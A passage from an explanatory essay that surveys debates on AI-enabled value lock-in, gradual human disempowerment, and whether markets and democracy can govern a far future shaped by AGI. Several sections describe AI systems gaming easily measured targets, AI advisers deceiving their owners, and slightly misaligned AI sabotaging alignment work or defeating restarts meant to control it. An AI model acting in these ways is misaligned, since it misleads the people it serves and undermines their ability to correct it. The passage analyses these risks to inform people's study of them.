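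If some line of thought kept changing the systems' values, the institution could forbid it. In the extreme case, it could stop all philosophy and invention, so that no unfamiliar question ever arose. Even an incoherent set of values might survive if nobody could examine it. But a civilisation that stopped inventing too early might never be able to leave Earth.

### Natural disasters, and how much the argument claims

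Ord puts the risk that a natural disaster will cause human extinction or an irreversible collapse at about 1 in 10,000 this century. If that risk stayed constant, humanity would have only about a 37 per cent chance of lasting a million years. A civilisation of machines should do better, partly because it could not catch biological diseases. Asteroids and supervolcanoes threaten the whole world mainly by throwing up dust that blocks sunlight and kills plants, but AI systems running on nuclear power could survive until the dust cleared. The sun will make Earth uninhabitable for complex life in one or two billion years, but the institution would have had plenty of time to reach other stars by then.

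Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman regard the arguments about storage and outside disruption as solid, but are less sure that AI systems could be kept loyal. They know of no credible objection to complete stability, but they cannot rule out every source of drift. They are most confident that a civilisation could stay stable on Earth for millions of years, because it could give up growth and invention if necessary. Leaving aliens aside, they think it more likely than not that a society could be stable for a trillion years.

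Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that lock-in is feasible but say much less about whether anyone will attempt it. They allow that almost nobody might choose to build an institution with permanently fixed goals. Karnofsky thinks lock-in nevertheless becomes more likely over time, because a society that rejects it in one century may accept it in the next and, having accepted it even briefly, may never be able to reverse that choice. This reasoning holds only if lock-in lasts once it has begun.

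### Four further ways to make values last

In the same Forethought essay, MacAskill discusses other technologies that would give people more control over the future, including immortality. If Stalin could have uploaded his mind in the 1950s, he could have filled the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. Medicine that stopped ageing might have a similar but weaker effect, because the people who held power when it arrived could stay in power.

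People could also design their successors. MacAskill expects most future minds to be AI systems whose preferences somebody has chosen. A dictator whose subjects were designed never to rebel would not need secret police. If parents chose their children's moral outlook, moral progress might slow. Morality may advance in the way the physicist Max Planck thought science does, as an older generation dies and a new one grows up with different views.

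A third technology would let people rewrite their own minds. A religious zealot might choose unshakeable certainty, and a party loyalist might choose to become unable to support any other party. Social pressure could lead ordinary people to fix in place whatever beliefs were respectable at the time. Some of these changes would also remove any wish to undo them, as when someone chose to obey a religious teacher and to want to go on obeying.

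MacAskill also expects those in power to face fewer surprises, because inventions will run out and new technology will stop threatening their position. He expects better forecasting to help them avoid mistakes. He adds that even without a world ruler, a division of power could last if defenders kept an advantage over attackers.

Overall, MacAskill estimates that the variance in the value of the future will fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or AI taking power from people. Variance measures how widely the possible values are spread around their average. A fall of a third could mean a one-in-three chance that events settle the future's value completely, or a certain but partial narrowing of the possible values. In the second case, the standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) would shrink by only 18 per cent. MacAskill bases the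 estimate on personal judgement, not a model.

### Lock-in escape velocity

A group could secure power for a million years in stages. MacAskill imagines leaders of a world government who can be fairly sure of staying in office for 10 years. They use those years to secure their power for the next 20, and those 20 to secure it for the next 40. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity", after the speed a rocket needs to leave Earth without falling back.

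The table gives an invented example in which each period is twice as long as the one before. In one case, the ruler has a 10 per cent chance of losing power in every period. In the other, the chance is 10 per cent in the first period and halves with each period after that.

| Periods survived | Total time | Chance of survival if the risk stays at 10 per cent per period | Chance of survival if the risk halves each period |
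|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 years | 90% | 90% |
| 3 | 70 years | 73% | 83% |
| 10 | about 10,000 years | 35% | 81% |
| 17 | about 1.3 million years | 17% | 81% |
| 30 | about 10.7 billion years | 4% | 81% |

If the risk per period is constant, the ruler's chance of survival falls towards zero, but if the risk halves each period, that chance never falls below about 81 per cent, because the later risks add up to little. In that case, the ruler faces most of the danger in the first few decades.

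Even the constant-risk column favours the ruler, because a 10 per cent risk in each of a series of lengthening periods means that the risk per year keeps falling. If the ruler instead had a 10 per cent chance of losing power every 10 years, the chance of survival would drop to 4 per cent after 300 years. Companies seem closer to this second case. *The mortality of companies* cites research on Italian, Spanish and French firms whose lifespans roughly fit an exponential distribution, which is what results when an old firm is about as likely to fail in a given year as a young one. Survival does not automatically make an organisation safer, so the argument for escape velocity needs a reason why each period in power would make the next one more secure.

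Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman give several reasons why values might become fixed permanently. An institution could learn from experience how to build more stable AI systems, and could secure its position before deciding on its final values. Rulers would also have selfish reasons to pursue stability. If AI compressed generations of upheaval into a few years, even a ruler who wanted only to die peacefully in office would have to make society much more stable than it is now. The surveillance and treaties needed for that might then be easy to keep in place for longer.

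### Whether the effects wash out

Few past decisions have had effects thousands of years later that anyone could have predicted, which is a reason to doubt that values could be fixed permanently. Some longtermists conclude that the far-future effects of present actions will "wash out", unless those actions prevent extinction. MacAskill replies that a long period of change does not imply that change will continue; a roulette ball, for example, moves unpredictably for a while and then settles in one slot.

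He also denies that extinction is such a special case. If humans died out but most other mammals survived, he thinks it more than 50 per cent likely that another species would eventually build a civilisation. If none did, he gives aliens around a 50 per cent chance of settling this part of the universe. Preventing extinction would then partly affect which civilisation lives here, and might be worth about 75 per cent less than it first appears. Anyone who still values it because humans would do better than their replacements is predicting how two civilisations will differ, as with an AI takeover.

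This is a good reply to people who make an exception for extinction, but it does not answer someone who thinks nobody can predict the far future at all. To answer that person, MacAskill has to rely on the particular mechanisms above, and the roulette comparison assumes that history, like the wheel, is slowing down.

### Whether competition would keep values changing

Hanson doubts that any of the new technologies would be enough to fix values permanently without a single ruler. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, he notes that bacteria compete fiercely even though biologists until recently thought individual bacteria were immortal, and immortal AI systems might do the same. He thinks MacAskill's only plausible route to a single ruler is a sudden leap in one AI's abilities, which Hanson considers unlikely. He adds that even a power that ruled Earth for a very long time would have to compete with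 aliens in roughly a billion years.

Hanson and Karnofsky had already argued about this in 2021. Karnofsky had described people who exist as software in a virtual environment that resets itself whenever some key feature changes. Hanson replied that such controls would be a ruinous disadvantage for a society that had to compete with others. He thought lock-in would need either a government over the whole civilisation or a great advantage for defenders, and that neither had much to do with whether people were digital. Karnofsky answered that a society could reset its people's minds and keep the results of their research, which would reduce the disadvantage. He added that modern states with very different ideologies and records on human rights have managed to compete with one another.

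Karnofsky accepts that military competition might keep the world changing forever, but suggests that the change could be predictable. The most productive and aggressive beings might spread through the galaxy and do little except work and gather resources. In a second kind of future, governments could fix whatever values they liked, and only in a third would events remain open. He argues that this century matters enormously if it decides which of the three comes about, even if the outcome is the open one.

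The objection about aliens is less serious, because a billion years of fixed values would still affect an immense number of lives. Hanson's doubts about a single ruler matter more, because the strongest version of the argument for lock-in assumes that such a ruler exists.

### Whether a mind that learns can keep its values

Hanson also points out in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* that lasting a long time is different from staying the same. Firms, cities and nations can outlive all their members, yet their values often change greatly. Software can last indefinitely too, but it "consistently rots". Hanson sees many reasons to doubt that anyone will build the kind of AGI some people imagine, whose values sit in a separate part of its mind that learning cannot change.

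Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman share part of this doubt, which is why they rely on resets, supervisors and votes instead of assuming that each mind will stay the same. Firms and nations have never been able to consult an exact copy of a founder, but a fresh copy knows nothing about the world it has to judge. The more the world has changed, the more the institution must teach the copy, and the more chances there are for its values to shift. An institution can therefore keep its values most reliably by keeping the world simple and familiar, but it would then give up much of what AGI could offer.

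Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman also say their conclusion would be limited if careful moral reflection led every kind of mind to similar answers. Institutions that allowed such reflection would then end up acting alike, whatever values they began with. Only institutions that refused to think about some questions could fix values of their own choosing.

### Stability that protects good institutions

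Tools that preserve a dictator's values could also preserve elections. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman point out that loyal AI systems could prevent revolutions without leaving voters powerless. MacAskill suggests that America's founders may turn out to have secured some of their values for a very long time. If the United States led the way to superintelligence and the AI-enforced institutions that followed drew on its constitution, those eighteenth-century values could shape the far future.

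MacAskill uses the term "lock-in paradox" for the need to lock in some institutions in order to keep values open. Hanson, who quotes the phrase in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, thinks this remedy could itself cause value lock-in, because a central power strong enough to limit competition and protect open debate would also be strong enough to impose its own values. He expects values to converge much faster under such a power than through competition.

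Formation Research looks for ways to make a bad lock-in easier to escape. Its proposals include adding random errors to an AI system while it runs, restarting it at fixed intervals, and designing it to stop working after a certain time. The errors would probably make the system worse at everything else, and restarts would fail if it could redesign itself. *AGI and Lock-in* recommends resets for the opposite purpose, to preserve a system's original values. A restart would weaken an AI system's hold on power only if someone else was ready to take over while it was off.

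## The argument that people could lose influence step by step

People could also lose control of the future through many ordinary decisions that nobody makes for that purpose. The dominant institution that Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman describe, by contrast, needs founders who want their values to last. In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI researcher Paul Christiano imagined humanity "going out with a whimper" as AI systems became very good at hitting easily measured targets, such as fewer reported crimes, at the expense of what people actually wanted, such as less crime. Kulveit and colleagues published a broader argument in January 2025, and a shorter version, *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), followed at the International Conference on Machine Learning that July.

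### The six claims

The argument has six steps:

1. Economies, governments and other large social systems broadly give people what they want, but nothing guarantees that this will continue.
2. Two things keep these systems in line: deliberate acts such as voting, and the systems' need for human work and thought.
3. If the systems need people less, both of these weaken, and results may drift away from what people want.
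4. Where a system already rewards harmful results, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
5. The systems influence one another, so a failure in one can make the others worse.
6. If several systems fail together, people will probably end up unable to command resources or influence events, and perhaps unable to keep themselves alive.

The first two claims describe the present, and the other four are forecasts. The first requires only that societies have some degree of alignment that people could lose. Kulveit and colleagues do not call present societies just, and they note that markets still support human trafficking. 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice, supports the first claim by pointing out that human population, wealth and average lifespan have all grown greatly.

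Christiano's example of policing shows how the fourth claim could come true. A police force that has to reduce complaints can catch more criminals, or it can hide its failures and discourage people from complaining. Human officers sometimes hide failures and discourage complaints already. An AI system that could test a huge number of strategies would find many more ways to reduce complaints, and most of them might do nothing to reduce crime.

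### Why the need for people may matter more than votes

Kulveit and colleagues think that systems such as the economy serve people more because they need them (implicit alignment) than because people deliberately steer them (explicit alignment). People sometimes steer companies through boycotts, strikes and ethical shopping, but companies mostly serve people because households do the work and then spend what they earn. Consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of American GDP. If most income went to AI-run businesses that bought energy and computing power from one another, a company could prosper without selling anything to a household.

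Culture also depends on people, because customs and beliefs survive only if people adopt them and pass them on. A belief that ruins its followers therefore tends to die out with their community. This has limited how much harm ideologies could do, though it has never prevented harmful ones. If AI systems wrote, spread and consumed most of the world's ideas, an ideology could keep spreading even as its human followers died out.

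An early and mostly harmless case is "Sydney", the moody and sometimes hostile character that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, those posts entered the training data of later models, and unrelated AI systems can now take on the same character after a few lines of prompting. People still did much of the spreading, because they found Sydney interesting.

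The state is the clearest example. A government cannot treat its soldiers and police too badly, or do too much harm to the families they come from, because those forces could overthrow it or stand aside while others did. Individual soldiers and officials can also refuse an order. If a president loses an election and tells the army to keep him in office, the result stands only if enough officers disobey him. An army of obedient machines would remove that obstacle without any change to the constitution, and AI surveillance might let the government stop protests before they began.

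People can easily overlook this protection because nobody has ever seen a society without it. Even totalitarian states have needed human guards and informers. Voters might therefore credit elections with benefits that partly come from the state's need for people. The lack of a counterexample also makes the evidence for the third claim indirect. Rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue, come closest to a test, but they still need human soldiers and clerks.

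### Why people would hand over the work

Companies have several reasons to replace people even if their managers would prefer not to. A human expert takes years to train, while a company can copy an AI system for the price of the computing power. Employers must pay human staff a minimum wage and keep them safe, and few such rules apply to AI. Expectations can also speed up automation. If students avoid a profession because they expect AI to take it over, employers will find fewer skilled people to hire and have more reason to automate.

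Governments face pressure from foreign rivals, and AI officials would also appeal to rulers because they would not take bribes, build their own power bases or object on moral grounds. Kulveit and colleagues worry about the last of these traits. In private life, people may turn to AI for affection and patience they struggle to find elsewhere.

80,000 Hours describes how these pressures might unfold. At first, those who adopt AI do well. A financial firm's AI out-trades its human rivals and a politician with AI advisers wins elections, so competitors copy them. Later, a company's board overrules its AI and the share price collapses, because the AI had the better strategy. Officials discover that they do not understand the systems behind public services well enough to change them. It might become clear only then that these systems have been pursuing measures of success that differ from what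 is good for people.

### Living well without influence

Kulveit and colleagues compare relative disempowerment, in which people stay prosperous but lose their influence, to the position of many Indigenous cultures in North America. Modern tools have helped Indigenous artists make more elaborate work and reach more people, yet their cultures remain marginal within the countries around them. Human culture might similarly flourish but be marginal in a civilisation shaped mostly by AI systems.

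A relatively disempowered country might have little crime, excellent public services and regular elections. Its politicians would still pass laws, but they would ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing ones meant. Under absolute disempowerment, the law might become too complicated for any person to follow, and the state might treat human involvement as a security risk. Even then, people might have cheap, endless entertainment and cheap mood-improving drugs while they struggled to afford land and energy.

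Relative disempowerment does not have to become absolute. Kulveit and colleagues still consider it an enormous loss, because humanity could no longer direct most resources towards ends it chose. *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, an August 2025 post on the AI Alignment Forum, rejects the assumption that handing decisions to AI is bad in itself. It argues that people are often selfish and incompetent, and that a capable AI system that shared their aims might give them more effective control over events, much as a good lawyer gives a client more control over a court case. This comparison holds only as long as people can dismiss the AI system, as a client can dismiss a lawyer.

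### How the economy, culture and the state affect one another

Kulveit and colleagues argue that connections between systems can do harm as well as good. These connections might let a healthy system correct a failing one, as when a government regulates an industry. But for decades, tobacco companies used their money to influence both governments and public attitudes to smoking. In future, companies that profit from replacing people could spend some of those profits persuading voters and legislators to let them replace more.

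Attempts at repair can also backfire, a problem Kulveit and colleagues call a shifted burden. Suppose AI takes most people's jobs, and the government taxes AI companies to pay every citizen an income. This solves the immediate problem, but it gives the state leverage over citizens, who now depend on it for their income. The state also has less need to keep serving them, because they have lost their leverage as workers and it no longer depends on their taxes.

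Two of the paper's co-authors discussed the subject in interviews later in 2025, Raymond Douglas in Forethought's *Is gradual disempowerment inevitable* and the computer scientist David Duvenaud with 80,000 Hours. Duvenaud expects that people living on state payments would feel forced to become full-time activists, because lobbying for a larger payment would be their only way to get ahead. They might also have to compete with digital minds. The resources that support one person could perhaps run millions of virtual beings who seemed kinder and more deserving, and people might come to think it irresponsible to spend so much on a "legacy human".

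The burden can shift in other directions too. A government that protects its citizens from manipulative AI content gains power over what they see and hear. Giving voters more direct control over the government would guard against that, but would leave the government more exposed to whatever had manipulated the voters.

The shifted burden is a good reason to distrust remedies that rely on a single institution, but it does not show that they must fail. Using the state to repair the economy works if the state still serves its citizens. Connections between systems can spread improvements as well as failures, so the connections described in the fifth claim make matters worse only if the third claim is already true of several systems. Kulveit and colleagues expect it to be true of several because companies, governments and people in their private lives all have an incentive to replace people at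 the same time.

### Whether people would notice and act

The argument would be weak if it required nobody to notice what was happening. The table takes its main steps in turn.

| Step | Would people notice? | What would have to stop them from reversing it |
|---|---|---|
| Companies and governments adopt AI | Yes, and many would welcome it | Those who hold back lose to their rivals |
| AI takes over most work and decisions | Yes | People cannot agree on a remedy, or the remedy makes them more dependent |
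| Results drift away from what people want | Perhaps not, because the measured results still look good | The systems are too complicated for people to repair |
| People can no longer regain their influence | Probably | AI systems run the economy, the police and the army |

Only the third step depends much on people failing to notice. Christiano expects people to recognise misleading targets at first and replace them with better ones. As the systems grow more complicated, people will need AI to do this, and that AI will have measurable targets of its own. Many people will sense that something has gone wrong, but they may never agree on when it happened, and for a while they really will be getting richer.

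At the last step, people could fully understand their position and still be unable to change it. In a 2021 interview with AXRP, a podcast about AI safety, Christiano said that people would eventually be unable to undo the changes because almost everyone "doing anything in the world", by which he meant mainly AI systems, would oppose it.

The case for gradual disempowerment therefore requires most people to become determined to act only after they have lost the power to do so. *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment* argues that this is less likely than in a sudden takeover, because people have time to study a slow process and to use AI to help them respond. If everyone were heading for absolute disempowerment, they would all have a very strong reason to prevent it.

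The same post describes how people might ignore the warnings. In a world with about 20 leading AI companies and hundreds of smaller ones, those who gave their AI systems the most freedom would get ahead. They would come to hold beliefs that justified this, such as that AI systems deserve resources of their own or that nobody needs to think 20 years ahead. Truthful AI would still be on sale, but most customers would prefer a product that played down the danger. The minority who worried would start fewer companies and own a shrinking share of the economy.

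### Whether competition forces everyone to follow

Competition matters most to the first step, and its strength depends partly on who is competing. A government can make all the companies in its territory follow the same rule, so that none of them gains by breaking it, but there is no world government to do the same for countries. Christiano expects countries that slow down to fall behind quickly, economically and militarily.

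How quickly depends on how much growth they give up. Suppose two countries start with economies of equal size. One hands its decisions to AI and grows by 10 per cent a year, while the other keeps people in charge and grows by 7 per cent. The first economy will be twice the size of the second after

ln 2 / ln(1.10 / 1.07) ≈ 25 years.

If two countries start at the same size and the more cautious one grows at 7 per cent a year while its rival grows at 10, the rival will be twice as large in about 25 years. If the rates are 10 and 30 per cent, it will take about four years. Even then, the smaller country can survive, as many countries do today next to one twice their size. Competition forces everyone to reduce human oversight only if oversight slows growth a lot and falling behind is very dangerous, and Kulveit and colleagues don't estimate the size of either effect.

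*Thoughts on gradual disempowerment* adds that the few dozen people who run the leading AI companies and the most powerful governments would make the most important decisions. They would not want to lose power, and they would have truthful AI advisers if engineers had learned to build them. They would also deal with each other repeatedly. Each side may gain by breaking an agreement in a single encounter, but cooperation can last over repeated ones because each can punish the other for cheating.

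### Whether owners would keep control

Competition may push people to delegate their work without pushing them to give away what they own. An investor who lets an AI system manage a fortune unsupervised can still own it. *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment* therefore argues that when wages disappear, income will flow to the people who own companies, land and computers. If AI systems did earn wages, rapid production of new systems might drive those wages down to the cost of running the systems, or governments could tax the wages heavily. People with money can also still decide which films, news and companions they pay for.

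This is a strong objection to the claim that everyone would lose influence, but a poor defence of the present distribution of power, because a small minority owns most of the capital. The post accepts that ordinary people might lose their influence step by step, without anyone plotting to take it, leaving power with a small elite. It guesses that a world in which AI systems do what their designers intend, yet every human loses power, is ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI. Kulveit and colleagues quote a much more alarming guess by the AI researcher Andrew Critch, who sees a 50 per cent chance that humanity will gradually cede the Earth to AGI and die out as a result, though he does not limit this to cases where AI does what its designers intend.

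Owners might also lose control of what they own. Christiano imagines shareholders whose AI advisers merely convince them that their money is changing the world. In the Future of Life Institute's *How Humans Could Lose Power Without an AI Takeover* (2025), Duvenaud considers how property rights could erode. Kulveit and colleagues mention the English landed aristocracy, which was powerful when the industrial revolution began but lost power to entrepreneurs. This example shows that old wealth may not be enough to keep power during rapid growth. But the entrepreneurs were people, so it doesn't show whether AI systems would gain power.

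Christiano's shareholders are deceived because their advisers do not serve them honestly. *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment* argues that gradual disempowerment is most distinctive when AI systems are slightly misaligned, enough to mislead people but not enough to seize power. The post says this situation probably would not last. If millions of AI systems worked on the problem for years, they would probably either make AI much more trustworthy or sabotage the effort. Sabotage would bring back the familiar danger of a takeover. A third possibility is that engineers learn how to make AI truthful but customers do not want truthful AI.

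### Whether the public would fight back

The philosopher Petr Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises gradual scenarios for treating the public as passive. He argues that Kulveit and colleagues describe positive feedback, in which each change strengthens the next, but leave out negative feedback, in which a change provokes a reaction that slows or reverses it. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers broke threshing machines in the early 1830s. More recently, writers have gone on strike for rules on the use of AI, and some protesters have gone on hunger strike. Workers threatened by AI are often highly skilled, which may help them organise.

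Expectations can also change events. If enough customers believe a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it does fail. A forecast of disempowerment could have the opposite effect, by alarming people into preventing it. Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for the point at which people's reactions to the expected arrival of very powerful AI become strong enough to redirect its development. This could happen before such AI exists.

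He expects society to divide. People whose jobs depend on AI companies would defend the industry, and people who had lost work or independence would oppose it. Some people who grew up with AI companions might become attached to them, while others might resent their control. The effects would also differ between countries. The European Union's labour protections and social security might soften the shock, and the Chinese Communist Party could keep tight control over how companies used AI.

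The charge of passivity is partly fair. Kulveit and colleagues say little about revolt, beyond suggesting that AI-run security forces could contain it. But they do discuss negative feedback through regulation and redistribution, and they use the shifted burden to explain how it might fail. The machine-breakers are also an imperfect precedent, since Jedlička acknowledges that the direct effect of such revolts was often short-lived. Protesters today have an advantage because governments still need human workers and soldiers, but they could lose it.

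Differences between countries make worldwide disempowerment less likely, but they do not remove the pressure to compete. Kulveit and colleagues warn that if only some countries limit AI, the countries with the strongest economies may be those where people have the least influence. Jedlička himself expects continuing rivalry over AI, and possibly war.

Jedlička does not offer his account as a predictive model. He accepts that some paths could still end in disempowerment, and that a government that crushed a revolt might emerge stronger. Events might even follow the gradual scenario for a long time before unrest suddenly broke out, and by then the army might have no soldiers who could refuse to fire on the rebels.

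## The argument that markets and democracy can steer the far future

In *Liberalism Forever*, Goldstein and Salib defend what they call long-term liberalism, the view that markets and democracy are the best institutions for the far future as well as for today. They identify the conditions behind the standard arguments that economists and political theorists give for these institutions, then ask whether AGI, space settlement or explosive growth would break those conditions. They conclude that most of the arguments survive and several become stronger.

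Long-term liberalism is a claim about which institutions do best, and it sets no minimum for how good the result will be. Goldstein and Salib allow that liberal institutions might achieve only 10 per cent of the physically possible value, but they would still prefer them if no others could achieve as much. They can therefore accept that good futures are a narrow target, as Moorhouse and MacAskill argue, and still oppose giving up elections or markets to improve the odds.

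Their method makes the case easy to check piece by piece, but it can miss a condition that nobody wrote down because it has always held. Kulveit and colleagues think the need for human work is such a condition.

### What prices reveal

In 1945 the economist Friedrich Hayek argued that the knowledge an economy depends on is scattered among millions of people, and that much of it is tacit, so they could not put it into words. For example, a tenant may not know what a quiet street is worth to her until she has to choose between a quiet flat at £1,200 a month and a noisy one at £1,000. Her choice, with thousands of others, affects rents, which builders use to decide where to build. The prices of shares, insurance and commodities reflect people's forecasts in the same way, because anyone who knows something about next year's harvest can profit by trading on it.

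Goldstein and Salib distinguish collecting knowledge from drawing it out of people. Computers already help planners collect and analyse far more data than Soviet officials could, and AI will help them further, but drawing knowledge out is harder. Hayek suggested in 1968 that some of this knowledge does not even exist until people face real prices and choose, in which case the tenant would have no figure in mind for a planner to find.

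An AI system that had observed the tenant for years might still predict her choice before she made it. Even then, prices would have one advantage, because the tenant has to pay for what she says she wants, whereas people who only report their needs to a planner have a reason to exaggerate them.

Hayek's argument looks weaker for production than for consumption. If AI systems do most of the work, the know-how that he said was in workers' heads will be in software that a planner could copy and test.

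### The welfare theorems

An allocation of goods is Pareto efficient if no change could make one person better off without making someone else worse off. According to the first welfare theorem, competitive markets reach a Pareto efficient allocation. The theorem assumes that no buyer or seller is large enough to influence prices, that everything people care about has a price, and that buyers know what they are getting.

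Shared prices produce this result. If a loaf costs as much as two apples, people keep buying until one more loaf is worth two more apples to them. Because this is true of everyone, no further swap could benefit both sides.

An allocation in which one person owns almost everything can be Pareto efficient, so efficiency does not guarantee fairness. The second welfare theorem states that competitive markets can reach any Pareto efficient allocation, including fairer ones, if the government first redistributes wealth in the right way. The theorem requires transfers that do not change how people behave, and it rules out large economies of scale.

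Redistribution matters because markets give more weight to the wants of people with more money. If wellbeing rises with the logarithm of income, as economists commonly assume, moving £1,000 from someone earning £1 million to someone earning £10,000 adds about 95 times as much wellbeing as it removes. Goldstein and Salib therefore defend markets together with taxes and transfers.

### Whether a perfect AI planner could do better

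Goldstein and Salib imagine a world in which nothing is left to invent and a superintelligent planner with all the information it needs tries to maximise welfare. They argue that even this planner could not produce a better outcome than the market, because the market would already be Pareto efficient and transfers could produce any distribution of wealth. At most, the planner might reach the same result more cheaply.

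The welfare theorems imply that a perfect market and a perfect planner can do equally well. Real markets do not meet the theorems' conditions. Real governments mostly tax income and spending, which changes how much people work and buy. A planner that knew everyone's abilities could avoid this, but so could a government that had the same knowledge and kept markets.

Economies of scale are a more serious difficulty. Suppose an AI system costs $10 billion to build and one cent per use. The efficient price is one cent, but a private company charging that would never recover the $10 billion. A planner could charge one cent anyway, while a market would need a public subsidy to match that price. Without the subsidy, customers would pay more and use the system less. The claim therefore holds only for markets that a well-informed government corrects.

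Goldstein and Salib argue, more practically, that nobody choosing institutions today can assume a future planner will be perfect. A company that misjudges demand mostly harms its own investors, while a planner that does so can harm everyone at once. This is a better reason to keep markets than the theorems are.

### Innovation and abundance

Markets also reward innovation, because companies that innovate earn profits and replace those that do not. Economists who study long-run growth regard innovation as the main cause of rising living standards. This argument would fail if inventions ran out. Research suggests that good ideas have recently become harder to find, but Goldstein and Salib also cite the physicist Michael Nielsen, who suggests that discovering a field's basic laws may be only the start. For example, the theory of what machines can compute came before almost everything that people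 now do with computers.

Prices might also become pointless if everyone could have whatever they wanted, but Goldstein and Salib doubt that this will happen. Even people who are almost completely satisfied can prefer one thing to another, and population may grow along with production. If output rises a thousandfold and population five-hundredfold, each person has only twice as much as before.

### Concentrated ownership

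The welfare theorems fail when a few owners dominate a market. MacAskill and Moorhouse worry that whoever first reaches the resources of space will keep them indefinitely. Goldstein and Salib expect concentration to be a solvable problem. Owners can sell to people with better uses for a resource, and those who hold out for a higher price encourage others to invent substitutes. Standard Oil and U.S. Steel once had enormous advantages, and neither dominates world markets today. Democracies can also break up companies that become too powerful, as the United States did with Standard Oil.

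In an interview that Forethought released in July 2026, Goldstein and Salib also doubted that anyone could monopolise energy in space, because newcomers could always add more solar collectors around a star. Newcomers could do this only until the collectors caught most of the star's light.

The economic damage from a monopoly has limits. In the simplest textbook case, where demand falls in a straight line as the price rises and each unit costs the same to make, a monopolist sells half as much as competing firms would. This eliminates a quarter of the possible gains from trade.

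The lasting effect on wealth may matter more. Someone who claimed an asteroid belt and sold it at its full price would no longer control the asteroids but would be just as rich. On Forethought's podcast *ForeCast* (2026), the economist Philip Trammell discussed why full automation could cause runaway inequality and make inheritance far more important. In their own interview, Goldstein and Salib treated inequality as a fairly dull problem with a known solution, taxes and transfers. That solution works as long as voters can still make the owners pay the taxes.

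### Who should own space

MacAskill and Moorhouse raise common ownership and equal shares for everyone as possibilities, without endorsing either. Goldstein and Salib object that both would slow growth. Under common ownership, people have little reason to improve a resource if others will take most of the benefit, although some communities manage shared resources well.

Very small shares cause a different problem, because any owner can block a project. If a project needs the consent of 1,000 owners and each is 99 per cent likely to agree, the chance that all agree is 0.004 per cent. Goldstein and Salib prefer clear, medium-sized holdings, even if they go to whoever arrives first. In the interview they suggested that auctions might work better than dividing space equally.

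This objection to equal shares is hard to reconcile with their forecast that AI will make bargaining very easy. If people could buy and combine small shares with almost no effort or expense, equal shares would also end up being used efficiently. There would then be little economic reason to prefer first-come ownership, and the choice could depend on fairness.

### Harm to others, and the cost of bargaining

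An externality is a cost or benefit that a deal imposes on people outside it, such as smoke from a factory. Goldstein and Salib, following the economist Ronald Coase, see externalities as failures to bargain. Suppose a factory gains £100 by polluting and its neighbours lose £150. If the neighbours have a right to clean air, the factory would have to pay more for their consent than it gains by polluting. If the factory has a right to pollute, the neighbours can pay it £120 to stop. The pollution ends in both cases, and the legal right affects only who bears the cost.

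People often fail to make such deals because of transaction costs, which are the costs of finding partners, checking facts, and writing and enforcing contracts. Goldstein and Salib expect these costs to fall as AI gets better at verifying quality, detecting fraud and monitoring promises. They borrow the term "Coasean singularity" from Shahidi and colleagues (2025) for the extreme case, in which people would bargain away every inefficiency and the main remaining question would be who starts with what.

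Easy negotiation would not solve every problem. If 150 neighbours each lose £1 because of smoke, each may refuse to pay and hope that the others will. Each also has a reason to misstate how much the smoke bothers them. For such cases, Goldstein and Salib rely on taxes equal to the harm done, like a carbon tax, and expect AI to make the harm easier to measure.

They also doubt that a larger population will make externalities much worse. Most harms are local, as when a driver causes a crash, while the effects most likely to reach everyone are good, such as scientific discoveries. A $1 billion discovery costs each person 12.5 cents if eight billion people share the bill, and one cent if 100 billion do.

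Some harms do spread, however. Elsewhere in the same paper, Goldstein and Salib take seriously Bostrom's hypothesis that technology may let ordinary people obtain very powerful weapons. If it is right, a single purchase could endanger a whole planet, and governments would have to prevent the harm because no tax collected afterwards would repair it.

Falling transaction costs might also weaken the state that corrects these failures. In another Forethought episode, the economist Sam Hammond discussed how these lower costs could push countries to privatise state functions, and how large numbers of AI-generated claims could overwhelm courts and regulators. He thinks states after AGI might look more like Dubai than Denmark. So although lower transaction costs help markets, it isn't clear that they help the combination of markets and democracy.

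### Longer lives and the distant future

Investors give little weight to events after their deaths, so markets neglect the far future. Goldstein and Salib expect markets to neglect it less if people or AI systems live for thousands of years, since even selfish investors would then want the distant future to be pleasant. If an investor discounts the future only for the chance of dying, a 1 per cent annual risk of death makes a benefit in 500 years worth 0.7 per cent of the same benefit today. A 0.01 per cent annual risk makes it worth 95 per cent.

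This helps the investor more than people who have not been born. Goldstein and Salib acknowledge that a selfish investor prefers projects whose profits nobody else can share. They point to new technology as a partial exception, because inventors who live long enough benefit from the faster growth their ideas cause, and later generations can use the ideas too.

Longer lives could also do political harm. A ruler who expects to live for millennia, like the immortal Stalin in MacAskill's example, has more reason to make his power permanent. Goldstein and Salib use the same danger as an argument for democracy, which can remove leaders who would otherwise stay in power.

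### Voting as a way to find the right answer

The oldest mathematical argument for democracy is Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785. Suppose voters choose between two options, one of which is better, and each voter independently has a 55 per cent chance of picking it. With 101 voters, the majority will be right about 84 per cent of the time, and with 1,001 voters, about 99.9 per cent.

Goldstein and Salib think this argument will weaken, because future technology should make individual forecasts very accurate. If one adviser is right 99 per cent of the time, even a perfect electorate can improve on that by only one percentage point.

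The theorem also depends on voters making independent mistakes. If they all consult the same AI system, a million votes may contain no more information than one. If each voter is 45 per cent likely to be right, the majority in a group of 101 independent voters will be right only 16 per cent of the time.

### Removing governments that fail

Voters have little reason to study policy, because a single vote almost never decides an election. Goldstein and Salib reply that voters need only notice that things are going badly and vote the government out; they don't need to know in advance which policy is best. Losing parties accept the result because they can win next time, and constitutional amendments let people repair their institutions.

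A simple model shows how much this can achieve. Suppose voters choose new governments blindly, so that half are good and half bad. At each election, they remove a bad government 70 per cent of the time and a good one 30 per cent of the time. In the long run, good governments must become bad as often as bad ones become good. If *g* is the share of terms under a good government, then

0.3 × 0.5 × *g* = 0.7 × 0.5 × (1 − *g*), which gives *g* = 0.7.

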